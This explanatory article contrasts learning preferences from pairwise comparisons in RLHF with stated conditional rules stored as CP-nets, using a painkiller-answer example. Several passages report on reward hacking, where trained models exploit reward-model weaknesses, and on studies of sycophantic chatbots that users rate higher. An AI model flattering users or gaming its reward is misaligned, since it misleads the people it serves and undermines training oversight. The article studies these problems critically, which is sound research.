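# Structured Conditional Preferences and Pairwise Comparisons for Learning Human Values

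## Two ways of telling a machine what people prefer

Preference learning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with learning what people want and storing it in a form a machine can use. A program that recommends flights needs a record of what its user likes, and so does a chatbot that must choose among many possible replies. Researchers have two main ways of getting such a record. In the first, people say which of two finished options is better, and a program fits a numerical score to many of these judgments. This is how developers usually teach preferences to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the second, which comes from older work on decision support, people state their preferences as conditional rules, such as "if the soup is fish, I prefer white wine to red".

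Both methods exist because nobody can rank every possible option. An *outcome* is an option that a person can compare with others: a flight, a treatment plan, an answer to a question. An *attribute* is a named property of an outcome that can take two or more values, such as the number of stops on a flight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) defines an outcome as a complete assignment of values to all the attributes, so each added attribute multiplies the number of outcomes. Ten yes/no attributes give 1,024 outcomes and 523,776 pairs of outcomes. Twenty give more than a million outcomes. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, conclude that assessing a person's preferences outcome by outcome is usually infeasible, and add that ordinary users often lack the patience, and sometimes the ability, to supply detailed rankings. Written answers are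 even harder to rank this way because nobody has a full list of their attributes.

The machine needs a *preference ordering*, a ranking of outcomes from better to worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to a person and compares one thing with another. Theorists usually assume that the ordering is complete, so that for any two outcomes the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They also assume that it is transitive, so that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Real people's preferences do not always meet these assumptions. The encyclopedia's example of an incomplete ordering is someone who cannot say whether they would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda go extinct.

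A *utility function* represents an ordering by giving each outcome a score $u$, such that the person prefers A to B exactly when $u(A) > u(B)$. In this basic version only the order of the scores matters, so doubling them all leaves the preferences they represent unchanged. Such a function can exist only if the ordering is complete and transitive.

### One person, asked in two ways

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to take a common painkiller. Three yes/no attributes describe each possible answer: whether it gives the dose, whether it carries a warning, and whether it is short, which makes eight outcomes. The person judging the answers prefers a dose to no dose, and short answers to long ones. Their preference about warnings depends on the dose. They want a warning if the answer gives a dose but would rather not have one if it doesn't, because a caution about exceeding an unstated amount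 is only a distraction.

A person is choosing between two answers about a drug. The first is "Take one tablet every six hours. More than four in a day can damage the liver." The second spends five paragraphs on how the drug works and gives neither a dose nor a warning. The person picks the first within a few seconds. This is a *pairwise comparison*, a judgment that one of two outcomes is better. But the answers differ in length, in whether they give a dose, and in whether they include a warning, and any of these differences could have decided the choice. A program that has only this choice to learn from could just as well conclude that the person wants warnings everywhere or that they care only about length.

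A more informative question compares two outcomes that differ in exactly one attribute. Such a pair is called a *swap*, and *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, 2018) bases its whole analysis of learning on swaps. The person prefers the first answer with the sentence about the liver to the same answer without it. When "The leaflet in the box explains how to take it" replaces the dose in both versions, the person prefers the one without the sentence about the liver. Whether the person wants the warning therefore depends on whether the answer gives the dose.

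The other approach is to ask for the rules directly. The same person says:

- I prefer an answer that gives the dose to one that does not.
- I prefer a short answer to a long one.
- If the answer gives the dose, I prefer a warning to no warning.
- If the answer gives no dose, I prefer no warning to a warning.

The last two are *conditional preferences*: each holds only when another attribute takes a given value. All four include the implicit condition "all else being equal", which the literature calls *ceteris paribus*. Boutilier and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table is better than a square one. He meant that a round table is better than a square one of similar height, wood, finish and price. Likewise, "I prefer a short answer to a long one" compares two answers that agree on the dose and the warning.

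Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two values of one attribute, and let $y$ be an assignment of values to all the others. The person prefers $x_1$ to $x_2$ ceteris paribus if they prefer $x_1y$ to $x_2y$ for every possible $y$. A conditional preference is weaker. It fixes some of the other attributes at stated values $z$, and requires only that the person prefer $x_1yz$ to $x_2yz$ for every assignment $y$ to the rest. One such rule can therefore replace several comparisons. Of the twelve swaps among the eight answers, the rule about the dose settles four, the rule about length settles another four, and the two rules about warnings settle the remaining four, two each. A CP-net, or conditional preference network, stores rules of this kind as a graph with a small table for each attribute.

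It can be hard to decide what "all else" includes. *Preference Logic*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a man who prefers red wine to white, ceteris paribus, but not if the red is poisoned and the white is not. "All else" therefore has to include whether each wine is poisoned, though few people would think to list that as an attribute.

The rules also specify less than they may seem to. As Boutilier and colleagues point out, ceteris paribus statements do not commit anyone to a trade-off between attributes. Two utility functions for the medicine example show this. The first gives 4 points for a dose, 2 points if the warning fits the dose (present with it, absent without it) and 1 point for being short. The second is the same but gives 10 points for being short.

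| Dose | Warning | Length | Score when short earns 1 | Score when short earns 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | short | 7 | 16 |
| yes | yes | long | 6 | 6 |
| yes | no | short | 5 | 14 |
| yes | no | long | 4 | 4 |
| no | no | short | 3 | 12 |
| no | no | long | 2 | 2 |
| no | yes | short | 1 | 10 |
| no | yes | long | 0 | 0 |

Both functions obey all four rules, but the first scores a long answer with a dose and a warning 6 and a short answer with neither 3, while the second scores the long answer 6 and the short one 12. The four rules alone don't determine which ranking matches the person's preferences, but one pairwise comparison between the two answers would.

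### How chatbots learn from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the training method that made pairwise comparisons standard for LLMs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual pipeline. Developers start with a model that has already learned to imitate good answers written by people. They collect several machine-written answers to a prompt and ask human annotators which is better. They then fit a *reward model* to these comparisons, which gives each answer a single numerical score meant to rise with human preference. Developers usually relate scores to choices with the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a person prefers one to the other. Finally, they train the LLM to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too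 far from the starting model. They add the penalty because the reward model is imperfect, and an LLM trained hard against it can find answers that exploit its weaknesses and are no better for the user.

Pairwise comparisons are attractive because judging answers is easier than writing them. Many people who could not write an ideal answer about a painkiller can tell which of two answers is better. Comparisons also spare developers from having to define "better". Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes preference data as a proxy that developers use because they cannot write human preferences down precisely enough to train against them.

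In nearly all of this data, the two answers respond to the same prompt but differ in many attributes at once. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public collection of human feedback, in which a user asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that political positions can change, and recommended checking recent sources. The annotator preferred the second answer. Presumably the correct name mattered most, but that answer was also longer, more cautious and more polite, and the recorded choice doesn't show how much each of these mattered. Lambert, in the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among the things that a reward model compresses into one number, along with the annotator's culture and the interface they used. Some interfaces allow ties and others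 force a choice. Even where annotators can say how much better one answer is, developers generally reduce the rating to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, call these same-prompt judgments "conditional". They mean conditional on the prompt, not on an attribute of the answer as in the medicine example. They also show that fixing the prompt is a convention. They asked people and ChatGPT to compare answers to different instructions, for instance to decide which of two summaries better fits its own article. Direct preference optimization is a common method that learns from same-prompt comparisons without a separate reward model. Training on the new data beat it by 5.2 percentage points in win rate on summaries and 3.3 on dialogue. ChatGPT supplied about 50,000 of the comparisons they collected and people only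 2,000, so the gain is stronger evidence about the format than about human judgment.

Fixing the prompt matters most when preferences depend on *context*, meaning information about the user or the situation that can change which output someone prefers. If the question about the painkiller comes from a nurse who gives it out every day, our person may no longer want the warning, even when the dose is there. The benchmark *PairPref* (2026) isolates this effect by keeping a user's lasting preference and request fixed and changing only the situation, so that the assistant should follow the preference in one case and set it aside in the other. A single same-prompt comparison cannot reveal such a change because both answers share the context, so the learner has to infer it from comparisons made under different prompts. Someone stating rules can include the nurse in the "if" condition, provided they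 think of her.

### What separates the two methods

One difference is expressiveness, the range of orderings that a method can represent. Two small tests of this are the warning that is good with a dose and bad without one, and the trade-off between length and content that the four rules left open.

Elicitation cost is the number of questions a person has to answer and the effort each one takes. Four sentences covered twelve swaps, but the person had to know which attributes mattered and be able to put their view into words, neither of which was necessary for choosing between two answers.

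People also contradict themselves. Someone may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or state two rules that conflict when both apply. The methods differ in whether they reveal such a contradiction, so that somebody can ask about it, or hide it in an average.

*Generalization* means correctly predicting preferences in cases unlike those used for learning. A system that learned from answers about painkillers will also be asked about antibiotics, and about combinations of attributes that nobody judged. Liu and colleagues count generalization among the basic statistical problems of RLHF, because reward models must generalize from limited and possibly biased observations. A rule about doses and warnings can be applied to a new medicine without extra work, but it may not be true of that medicine.

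### How far judgments and statements reach

Both methods capture less than the phrase "human values" suggests. They start from what people say or do when asked, and these can conflict. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. Naveed and Fain randomly assigned participants to one of four versions of the same chatbot, with 200 people discussing policy questions and 198 getting feedback on emails. The version instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement was right 81.9% of the time on a benchmark where a simulated user kept arguing for wrong answers, compared with 59.6% for the default version. But participants rated it less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The survey and the experiments involved different people, and the low ratings may reflect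 the chatbot's manner more than its accuracy. Still, a reward model fitted to those ratings would have favored the less accurate versions.

People's judgments can also go against what they would want for themselves in the long run. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on personal conflicts, with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than the others and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, participants trusted the flattering AI more and rated its replies as better.

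This seems to have a limit. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), in which participants rated conversations without knowing which model or instructions produced them, found strong evidence against any demand for more sycophancy than current models show. Naveed and Fain likewise found that their deliberately flattering versions earned no better ratings than the default. People may like roughly the amount of agreement they now get without wanting more.

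Asking for rules does not avoid the problem. *Preferences*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that philosophers disagree about whether a person's answer to "which do you prefer?" is a report on their own mind or just more behavior to interpret. Some define a further standard, the preferences a person would have after thorough deliberation, with full information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. The entry adds that there seems to be no easy way to infer these from a person's actual preferences. So the "human values" that either method can learn are those a system can infer from judgments and statements. The person in the medicine example might decide that every answer needs a warning after learning that most readers already have the box in their hand, but until then neither their choices nor their rules would show this.

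## The case for pairwise comparisons

Researchers often want a machine to behave in ways they can recognize but cannot define. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. A person can see whether the egg came out well, but nobody knows how to compute that from the robot's sensor readings. A programmer could write a simple reward function, a rule that turns the readings into a score, but the robot might then score highly without making a decent egg. The robot could instead copy a human demonstration, but people cannot easily demonstrate movements for a machine with many joints and a very different body.

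Christiano and colleagues instead asked people to compare pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a program controlling simulated robots or playing Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then picked the better clip. They could also call the clips equal or say they could not compare them. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. The program fitted a reward function to the answers, learned to maximize it, and sent new clips for comparison as its behavior changed.

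On eight robotics tasks, a program trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched one trained on the task's true reward. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, the method matched or beat ordinary training on only some games, and with human feedback it never got past the first level of Qbert. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, by answering 900 comparisons themselves in less than an hour.

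They preferred comparisons to numerical scores because they found that people gave more consistent answers that way. They also tested whether the format mattered to the learner, by training it on each clip's true total reward instead of comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because reward sizes varied so much, while neither format was consistently better on Atari. This test used exact scores from the simulator, so it didn't measure human consistency. The evidence for that is the team's experience of collecting feedback.

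Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to language. They collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and used them to train LLMs with RLHF. People preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. The RLHF models also summarized news articles well, although they had trained only on Reddit. Because the comparisons took thousands of hours of paid work, the team could not collect an equal amount of high-quality written summaries, so the study doesn't settle whether a model learns more from an hour of comparisons than from an hour of writing.

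### From choices to scores

Both studies used the Bradley-Terry model to turn choices into scores. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $A$ and $B$, a reward model $r$ predicts that a person will prefer $A$ with probability

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}},$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. If $A$ scores 2 and $B$ scores 1, the difference is 1 and the probability is about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

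The reward model is usually an LLM with an extra layer that outputs one number. Developers fit it by minimizing the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over all the comparisons, where $y_w$ is the answer that the person chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected. With scores of 2 and 1, this loss is 0.31 if the person chose $A$ and 1.31 if they chose $B$. The unexpected choice also moves the scores more. Each choice pushes on the gap between the scores with a force equal to one minus the probability that the model gave it, so a vote for $A$ pushes with a force of 0.27 and a vote for $B$ with 0.73. If 73 people out of 100 choose $A$, the two sides balance at a gap of about 1. Disagreement between judges therefore determines how far apart the scores end up.

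This loss depends only on the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Scores of 102 and 101 fit the data as well as 2 and 1. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) states the general result that comparisons identify the reward only up to a constant, which can be different for every prompt. So a score of 5 for a poem and 2 for an answer about painkillers does not mean that the poem is better. One way to link the scales for different prompts would be to compare answers across prompts, as Bansal and colleagues did.

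This gap in knowledge is harmless for training an LLM. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt multiplies all these weights by the same factor, which cancels when they are scaled to sum to one. Doubling the scores, however, raises the predicted probability in the example from 0.73 to 0.88 and makes the LLM favor the higher-scoring answer more strongly. In the basic utility function, only the order of the scores mattered.

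All this assumes that one set of scores can reproduce how often people choose each answer. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls the Bradley-Terry model "correctly specified" when that is true. The assumption fails if, for example, most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

### What judges can leave unsaid

To state conditional rules, a person must first choose the attributes. Lambert opens his lecture on preference data with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two chatbots, and asks which is better. Most readers will have a favorite, but few could list the attributes that made them prefer it, let alone say how their preference for one attribute depends on another. Similarly, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) point out in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* that a passenger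 can easily say which of two car suspensions is more comfortable, though nobody can write comfort down directly as a formula.

A reward model can also learn distinctions that no judge put into words. Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of people in summaries, so that whoever did something in the post now had it done to them. Their larger reward model scored the original summary higher 97.2% of the time. They also had people improve summaries with the smallest edits they could make, which comes close to comparing outcomes that differ in one attribute. The reward model scored the improved version higher in 82.8% of cases, and a separate group of people preferred it in 84.1%. The judges worked from detailed instructions about what makes a good summary, so the model learned from both their instructions and their intuition.

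Conditional preferences are a harder test of pairwise comparisons. A neural reward model reads the whole prompt and answer, so it can in principle learn to raise the score for a warning when the answer gives a dose and lower it when the answer doesn't. Nobody has to state this rule, but the comparisons must include both cases. Privacy is a realistic example because whether an AI agent should reveal something depends heavily on the situation. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) tested reward models on 200 held-out comparisons. Before training, their accuracy in predicting people's choices was 0.43 to 0.52, which is near chance. Training added at least 0.29 in every model family, and the best model reached 0.83. But the reward that worked best in the study came from an untrained model that could read human annotations for each prompt. A reward model also can't learn a condition if the prompts leave out the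 relevant context.

Supporters also argue that the method scales and tolerates mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons and found that each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1%. A model with 6.7 billion parameters, trained on the largest dataset, came close to the accuracy of a single human judge. That standard is imperfect, since the researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons.

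Christiano and colleagues measured the effect of human error more directly by comparing human answers with perfect ones, which a program generated from the true reward. On the robotics tasks, human answers ranged from half as useful as perfect answers to equally useful. On most of the Atari games, human feedback performed about as well as perfect feedback or slightly worse. They also adjusted the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. This changes the 0.73 in the earlier example to 0.71 and limits the model's confidence in any prediction to 95%, however far apart the scores are, so that a careless click does less damage to what the model learns.

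### When the better answer is also the longer one

Random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but a consistent bias doesn't. One choice between the painkiller answers could not show what decided it, but reward models learn from many choices. If length and quality vary separately over thousands of pairs, short good answers will sometimes beat long bad ones, and a reward model that gives credit for length will predict those pairs wrongly. This argument depends on the data containing enough such pairs.

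The two answers in a pair often differ in ways besides quality, such as length. Developers can make training pairs cheaply by treating a stronger model's answer as the chosen one and a weaker model's as the rejected one. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that when both models came from the Qwen3 family, the chosen answer was longer in about 82% of pairs, typically by more than 500 characters. A learner could get most of those pairs right by counting characters. With the Olmo 2 family, the chosen answer was longer in only 55% of pairs, yet one such set still gave poor results, so the study looked at formatting habits such as bold text. More data of the same kind would not help because, as Lamparth and colleagues note, comparisons can leave an irrelevant feature indistinguishable from one that matters, however many a developer collects.

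Length bias has been present since the method was first used on language. The models that Stiennon and colleagues trained wrote longer summaries than the people they were compared with. Correcting for length cut the models' advantage by about five percentage points, but people still preferred the larger model's summaries about 65% of the time, so most of the improvement was not due to length. The bias was clearer in the reward model. When an edit both improved and shortened a summary, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

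Newer reward models still have length biases. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on school mathematics problems. They paired an incorrect answer with a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). A model without length bias should pick the correct answer equally often in both cases, but none of the five did. The oldest favored padding, while several recent ones penalized it so much that they could score a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Developers had trained these newer models on data curated to remove the preference for length, and the correction seems to have gone too far. All five also scored confident wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, which is a worse flaw than length bias in a model meant to teach honesty.

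Lambert describes one remedy, in which developers construct pairs whose label follows from a known difference. They ask a model the same question with and without an instruction such as "respond in all lowercase", and choose the answer that obeys it. Fein and colleagues describe another, which corrects the reward model after training. They average its internal activity on padded answers and on concise ones, take the difference as the direction that represents length, and remove that direction before the model computes a score. This reduced biases about length and hedging without significantly lowering accuracy on a general benchmark. It did not work well for flattery, which doesn't seem to correspond to any single direction.

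A developer can also subtract points for length, but the results are less predictable. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a reward with a penalty for every hundred tokens (word fragments). The answers became shorter but overconfident, and the model got fewer open-ended factual questions right, while its multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. Neither side effect appeared in training without the penalty. Their explanation is that length and confidence both correlate with the reward model's scores, so when a penalty offsets the gain from one, training pushes harder on the other. They reviewed 30 published works on such remedies and found none that reported enough evidence to rule this out. They recommend checking the answers that an LLM writes after training for changes in length, confidence and flattery, because measuring accuracy on a fixed set of test pairs cannot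 detect the problem.

Better tests help too. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds one from votes on Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two chatbots. It selects cases in which voters preferred the shorter or less heavily formatted answer. These cases separate style from preference without anyone rewriting an answer.

So confounding is manageable for attributes that someone has noticed, and length is the best-known example. But each of these remedies requires a developer to name the attribute first. This gives up part of the original advantage of pairwise comparisons, which was that nobody had to name the attributes.

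### Comparisons in current training

Developers no longer use comparisons for everything. If a program can check an answer, as with a mathematics problem or code that has to pass tests, they reward correctness directly. This is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes a reward for using software tools that does not involve comparing two attempts. The reward is mostly the share of required criteria the model met, with deductions for things it should not have done.

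NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) gives a sense of how much training still relies on comparisons, which remain in use where answers can't be checked. NVIDIA trained several specialist models and then taught one general model to imitate them. In the first stage of imitation, 20% of the prompts went to the specialist trained with RLHF, and 60% to the specialists in reasoning and in carrying out tasks. The RLHF specialist's share rose to 30% in the second stage, which concentrated on the quality of conversation and on vision.

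Many developers now also use a different kind of judge, a *generative reward model*, which is an LLM that writes out its reasoning about the answers before it scores them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which these models generalized better than traditional Bradley-Terry reward models, and its own judge was trained on human preference data, including Arena votes. Which kind works better may depend on model size. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models that output only a number did better at 7 to 8 billion parameters but improved little when scaled to 70 billion, while generative ones improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion.

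An AI judge can also make far more comparisons than people could. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a judge that compares every pair of answers the LLM produces for a prompt, which would mean 120 comparisons for 16 answers. As another way to counter length bias, the training gives answers a bonus for brevity only if their quality is high enough.

Anthropic uses comparisons alongside written principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behavior Anthropic wants from its Claude models and has a crucial role in training them. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude uses that document to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses. These rankings are still comparisons, but they start from a written text instead of a person's reaction. People are also still involved. Anthropic's June 2026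 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its paid crowd workers.

Researchers now also use comparisons to develop *rubrics*, written lists of criteria that a judge uses to score an answer. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) has a model propose five rubrics for each pair that people have judged, then revises or discards any that don't reproduce their choice. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains two models on ordinary preference data, one to write the criteria and one to score each answer separately, and rewards both when the preferred answer scores higher. *Open Rubric System* (2026) instead has the judge compare the answers directly, using criteria that adapt to them. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) combined human preferences with an AI's ratings of rubric quality and found that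 most of the useful signal came from the human preferences.

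## The case for stated conditional preferences

Philosophers wrote preferences as formal statements decades before anyone trained a reward model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, logicians often treat Sören Halldén's book *On the Logic of "Better"* (1957) as the start of the subject. Halldén added a symbol for "better than" and another for "equally good" to ordinary logic, and studied which conclusions follow from statements that use them.

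Georg Henrik von Wright, in *The Logic of Preference* (1963), added a principle that holds everything else constant. A person who prefers $p$ to $q$ must do so both when some unrelated fact $r$ is true and when it is false:

$$(p > q) \;\leftrightarrow\; \big((p \land r) > (q \land r)\big) \land \big((p \land \neg r) > (q \land \neg r)\big),$$

where $\land$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not". With principles like this one, von Wright could derive preferences that nobody had stated. The person in the medicine example prefers a short answer with the dose to a long one with the dose, since only the length differs. They also prefer a long answer with the dose to a long one without it, since only the dose differs. It follows that they prefer a short answer with the dose to a long one without it, even if they never compared the two.

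Hansson's 1996 remark about round tables shows that people make such statements in ordinary speech. Jon Doyle, Yoav Shoham and Michael Wellman had already brought them into AI in 1991 with their "logic of relative desire". Boutilier and colleagues note that this logic resembles von Wright's but supports more complicated inferences. They developed CP-nets because nobody had yet found a compact way to store such statements and compute with them efficiently.

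"Ceteris paribus" can also mean "all else being normal", which is a looser condition than "all else being equal". The two readings differ when the circumstances are unusual but the same for both options. Suppose someone asks about the painkiller and adds that the last answer was too brief to follow. A short reply and a long one can still match in every other attribute, so on the strict reading "I prefer a short answer to a long one" favors the short reply. On the loose reading, the rule doesn't cover this case because it is unusual. CP-nets use the strict reading, which a program can apply by checking whether two outcomes match in all their other attributes. A program would need a definition of "normal" to apply the loose one. The drawback of the strict reading is that people have to foresee the exceptions and write them in as conditions.

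### From rules to a CP-net

A CP-net saves space by recording which attributes a preference does not depend on. The exact notion is *conditional preferential independence*. Divide the attributes into three groups, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, and hold the third at the values $z$. Then $X$ is conditionally preferentially independent of $Y$ given $z$ if, for all values $x_1, x_2$ of $X$ and $y_1, y_2$ of $Y$,

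$$x_1y_1z \succeq x_2y_1z \quad \text{if and only if} \quad x_1y_2z \succeq x_2y_2z,$$

where $\succeq$ means "at least as good as". In other words, changing $Y$ never changes which value of $X$ the person prefers. In the medicine example, the preference about warnings is independent of length given the dose.

Boutilier and colleagues build the net in two steps. They first ask the person, for each attribute, which other attributes can change their preference about it. These are the attribute's *parents*. The person then ranks the attribute's values for every combination of its parents' values, all else being equal. The rankings make up a *conditional preference table*, and an arrow runs from each parent to its child. The painkiller net has one arrow, from dose to warning, and four table entries, one for each rule that the person stated:

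| Attribute | Parent | Condition | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | none | always | dose over no dose |
| Length | none | always | short over long |
| Warning | dose | the answer gives the dose | warning over no warning |
| Warning | dose | the answer gives no dose | no warning over warning |

An attribute can have several parents. In one of Boutilier and colleagues' examples, someone prefers a red shirt if their jacket and pants are the same color, and a white shirt otherwise. The shirt's table needs four rows, one for each combination of jacket and pants. The number of rows doubles with each additional yes/no parent, so the net stays small only if most attributes have few parents. Ten yes/no attributes with at most two parents each need no more than 40 rows, while a full ranking would list 1,024 outcomes.

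A net is *acyclic* if no attribute depends on itself through a chain of arrows. Boutilier and colleagues prove that every acyclic net has at least one ranking that satisfies it. Nets with cycles may be inconsistent, and checking whether they are is hard in general. Boutilier and colleagues recommend acyclic nets partly because they found it difficult to think of reasonable preferences that needed a cycle.

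To find the best outcome in an acyclic net, the program goes through the attributes once, parents before children, and gives each one the best value given its parents' values. Dose and length have no parents, so the program simply takes the preferred value of each, including the dose and making the answer short. It then reads the warning table's row for answers with a dose, and adds a warning. Each extra attribute adds only one step.

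The pass also works when the program cannot choose some of the values. If a hospital does not allow its chatbot to state doses, the program starts from "no dose", reads the last row of the table and leaves out the warning. This result is the best available because any other answer without a dose can be turned into it by changing attributes one at a time, parents first, to the values that the pass chose. None of these changes makes the answer worse, and at least one makes it better.

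Boutilier and colleagues describe applying this to the display of medical records. In their example, a doctor states preferences about how six parts of a record should appear. The doctor prefers to hide the CT image and, if it is hidden, to show the X-ray with its regions marked. When a reader asks to see one corner of the CT image, the program keeps that choice and runs the pass again. It now shows the X-ray without the marks and adds a summary of the notes.

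### The 22 pairs that four entries rank

Changing one attribute to a value ranked higher in its table is an *improving flip*. One outcome *dominates* another if a chain of improving flips leads from the second to the first. The worst painkiller answer is long and has a warning but no dose. Adding the dose and shortening the answer are both improving flips, so a short answer with a dose and a warning dominates the worst one. Boutilier and colleagues prove that, in an acyclic net, one outcome dominates another exactly when every ranking that satisfies the net puts the first higher. If neither outcome dominates the other, some of those rankings put one higher and some the other.

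At equal length, the painkiller net ranks all four combinations of dose and warning:

$$\text{dose and warning} \succ \text{dose alone} \succ \text{neither} \succ \text{warning alone}$$

The middle step is a little surprising, because the person never said which rule mattered more. An answer with a dose alone goes against the rule about warnings, and one with neither goes against the rule about doses. But the two answers differ only in the dose, so the rule about doses decides between them. Boutilier and colleagues show that in CP-nets generally, going against a preference about a parent is worse than going against one about its child.

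Length has no effect on the other preferences, and they have no effect on it. The eight answers form 28 pairs, which fall into four groups:

| Pair of answers | Pairs | Does the net rank them? |
|---|---|---|
| Same content, different length | 4 | yes, shorter first |
| Different content, same length | 12 | yes, better content first |
| One has better content and is shorter | 6 | yes, that one first |
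| One has better content but is longer | 6 | no |

The net therefore ranks 22 pairs. Twelve are swaps, which table entries rank directly, and the other ten follow from chains of flips. Only 14 of the 40,320 possible rankings of eight answers satisfy the net, and they differ only in how they order the six pairs that set brevity against content.

These six pairs matter only when the best answer is unavailable. For example, if the dose and the warning will not fit into a short answer, the chatbot has to choose between a long answer with both and a short one that leaves something out.

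The number of open pairs depends on how the attributes are connected. Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018), in *On the Distance Between CP-nets*, prove that a net with no arrows leaves the most pairs open. With three yes/no attributes, such a net leaves nine of the 28 pairs open. The painkiller net has one arrow and leaves six open. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, the preferred soup depends on the main course and the preferred wine depends on the soup. The only open pair is a dinner with the less preferred main course but the right soup and wine, and one with the preferred main course but the wrong soup and wine. So conditional preferences take more sentences to state but can settle more of the ranking.

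A program that only needs to display a list can work around open pairs. An online shop can show two products in either order if neither order contradicts the net. Boutilier and colleagues give a quick test for this. The program looks for an attribute on which the two outcomes differ but whose parents, their parents and so on have the same values in both. It can then put the outcome with the better value on that attribute first without contradicting the net. Suppose one answer is long and includes a dose and a warning, while another is short and includes neither. The dose favors the long answer and length favors the short one, so the test allows either order. The resulting list is consistent with what the person said, but part of its order is arbitrary.

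### Ethical priorities as a second net

A CP-net can represent ethical priorities as well as a person's tastes. Francesca Rossi, Andrea Loreggia, Nicholas Mattei, Brent Venable and their colleagues have proposed using one net for each, so that an AI system can compare what someone wants with what it ought to do. Greene, Rossi and colleagues set out the idea in *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (2016). They observed that ethical principles, like preferences, often come in degrees, and suggested adapting AI's existing tools for preferences to handle them. Their example of a conditional preference was to drive slowly rather than fast when on a country road.

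Rossi sketched, in slides on the subject, merging the two nets and giving priority to the moral one. *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (2018) likewise holds that ethical principles should override a person's preferences when the two conflict. The group then turned to measuring how serious a conflict is. In *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, Rossi and Mattei (2018) describe a procedure with two thresholds. If the distance between the nets is below the first threshold, the system follows the person's preferences. If the distance is greater, the system goes down the person's ranking until it reaches a compromise that is acceptable under the second threshold, which applies to the distance between individual decisions.

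Loreggia and colleagues define the distance between two nets by comparing how they rank every pair of outcomes. A pair adds 0 if both nets rank it the same way or neither ranks it, 1 if they rank it in opposite ways, and at least 0.5 but less than 1 if only one net ranks it. Dividing the total by the number of pairs that at least one net ranks keeps the distance between 0 and 1.

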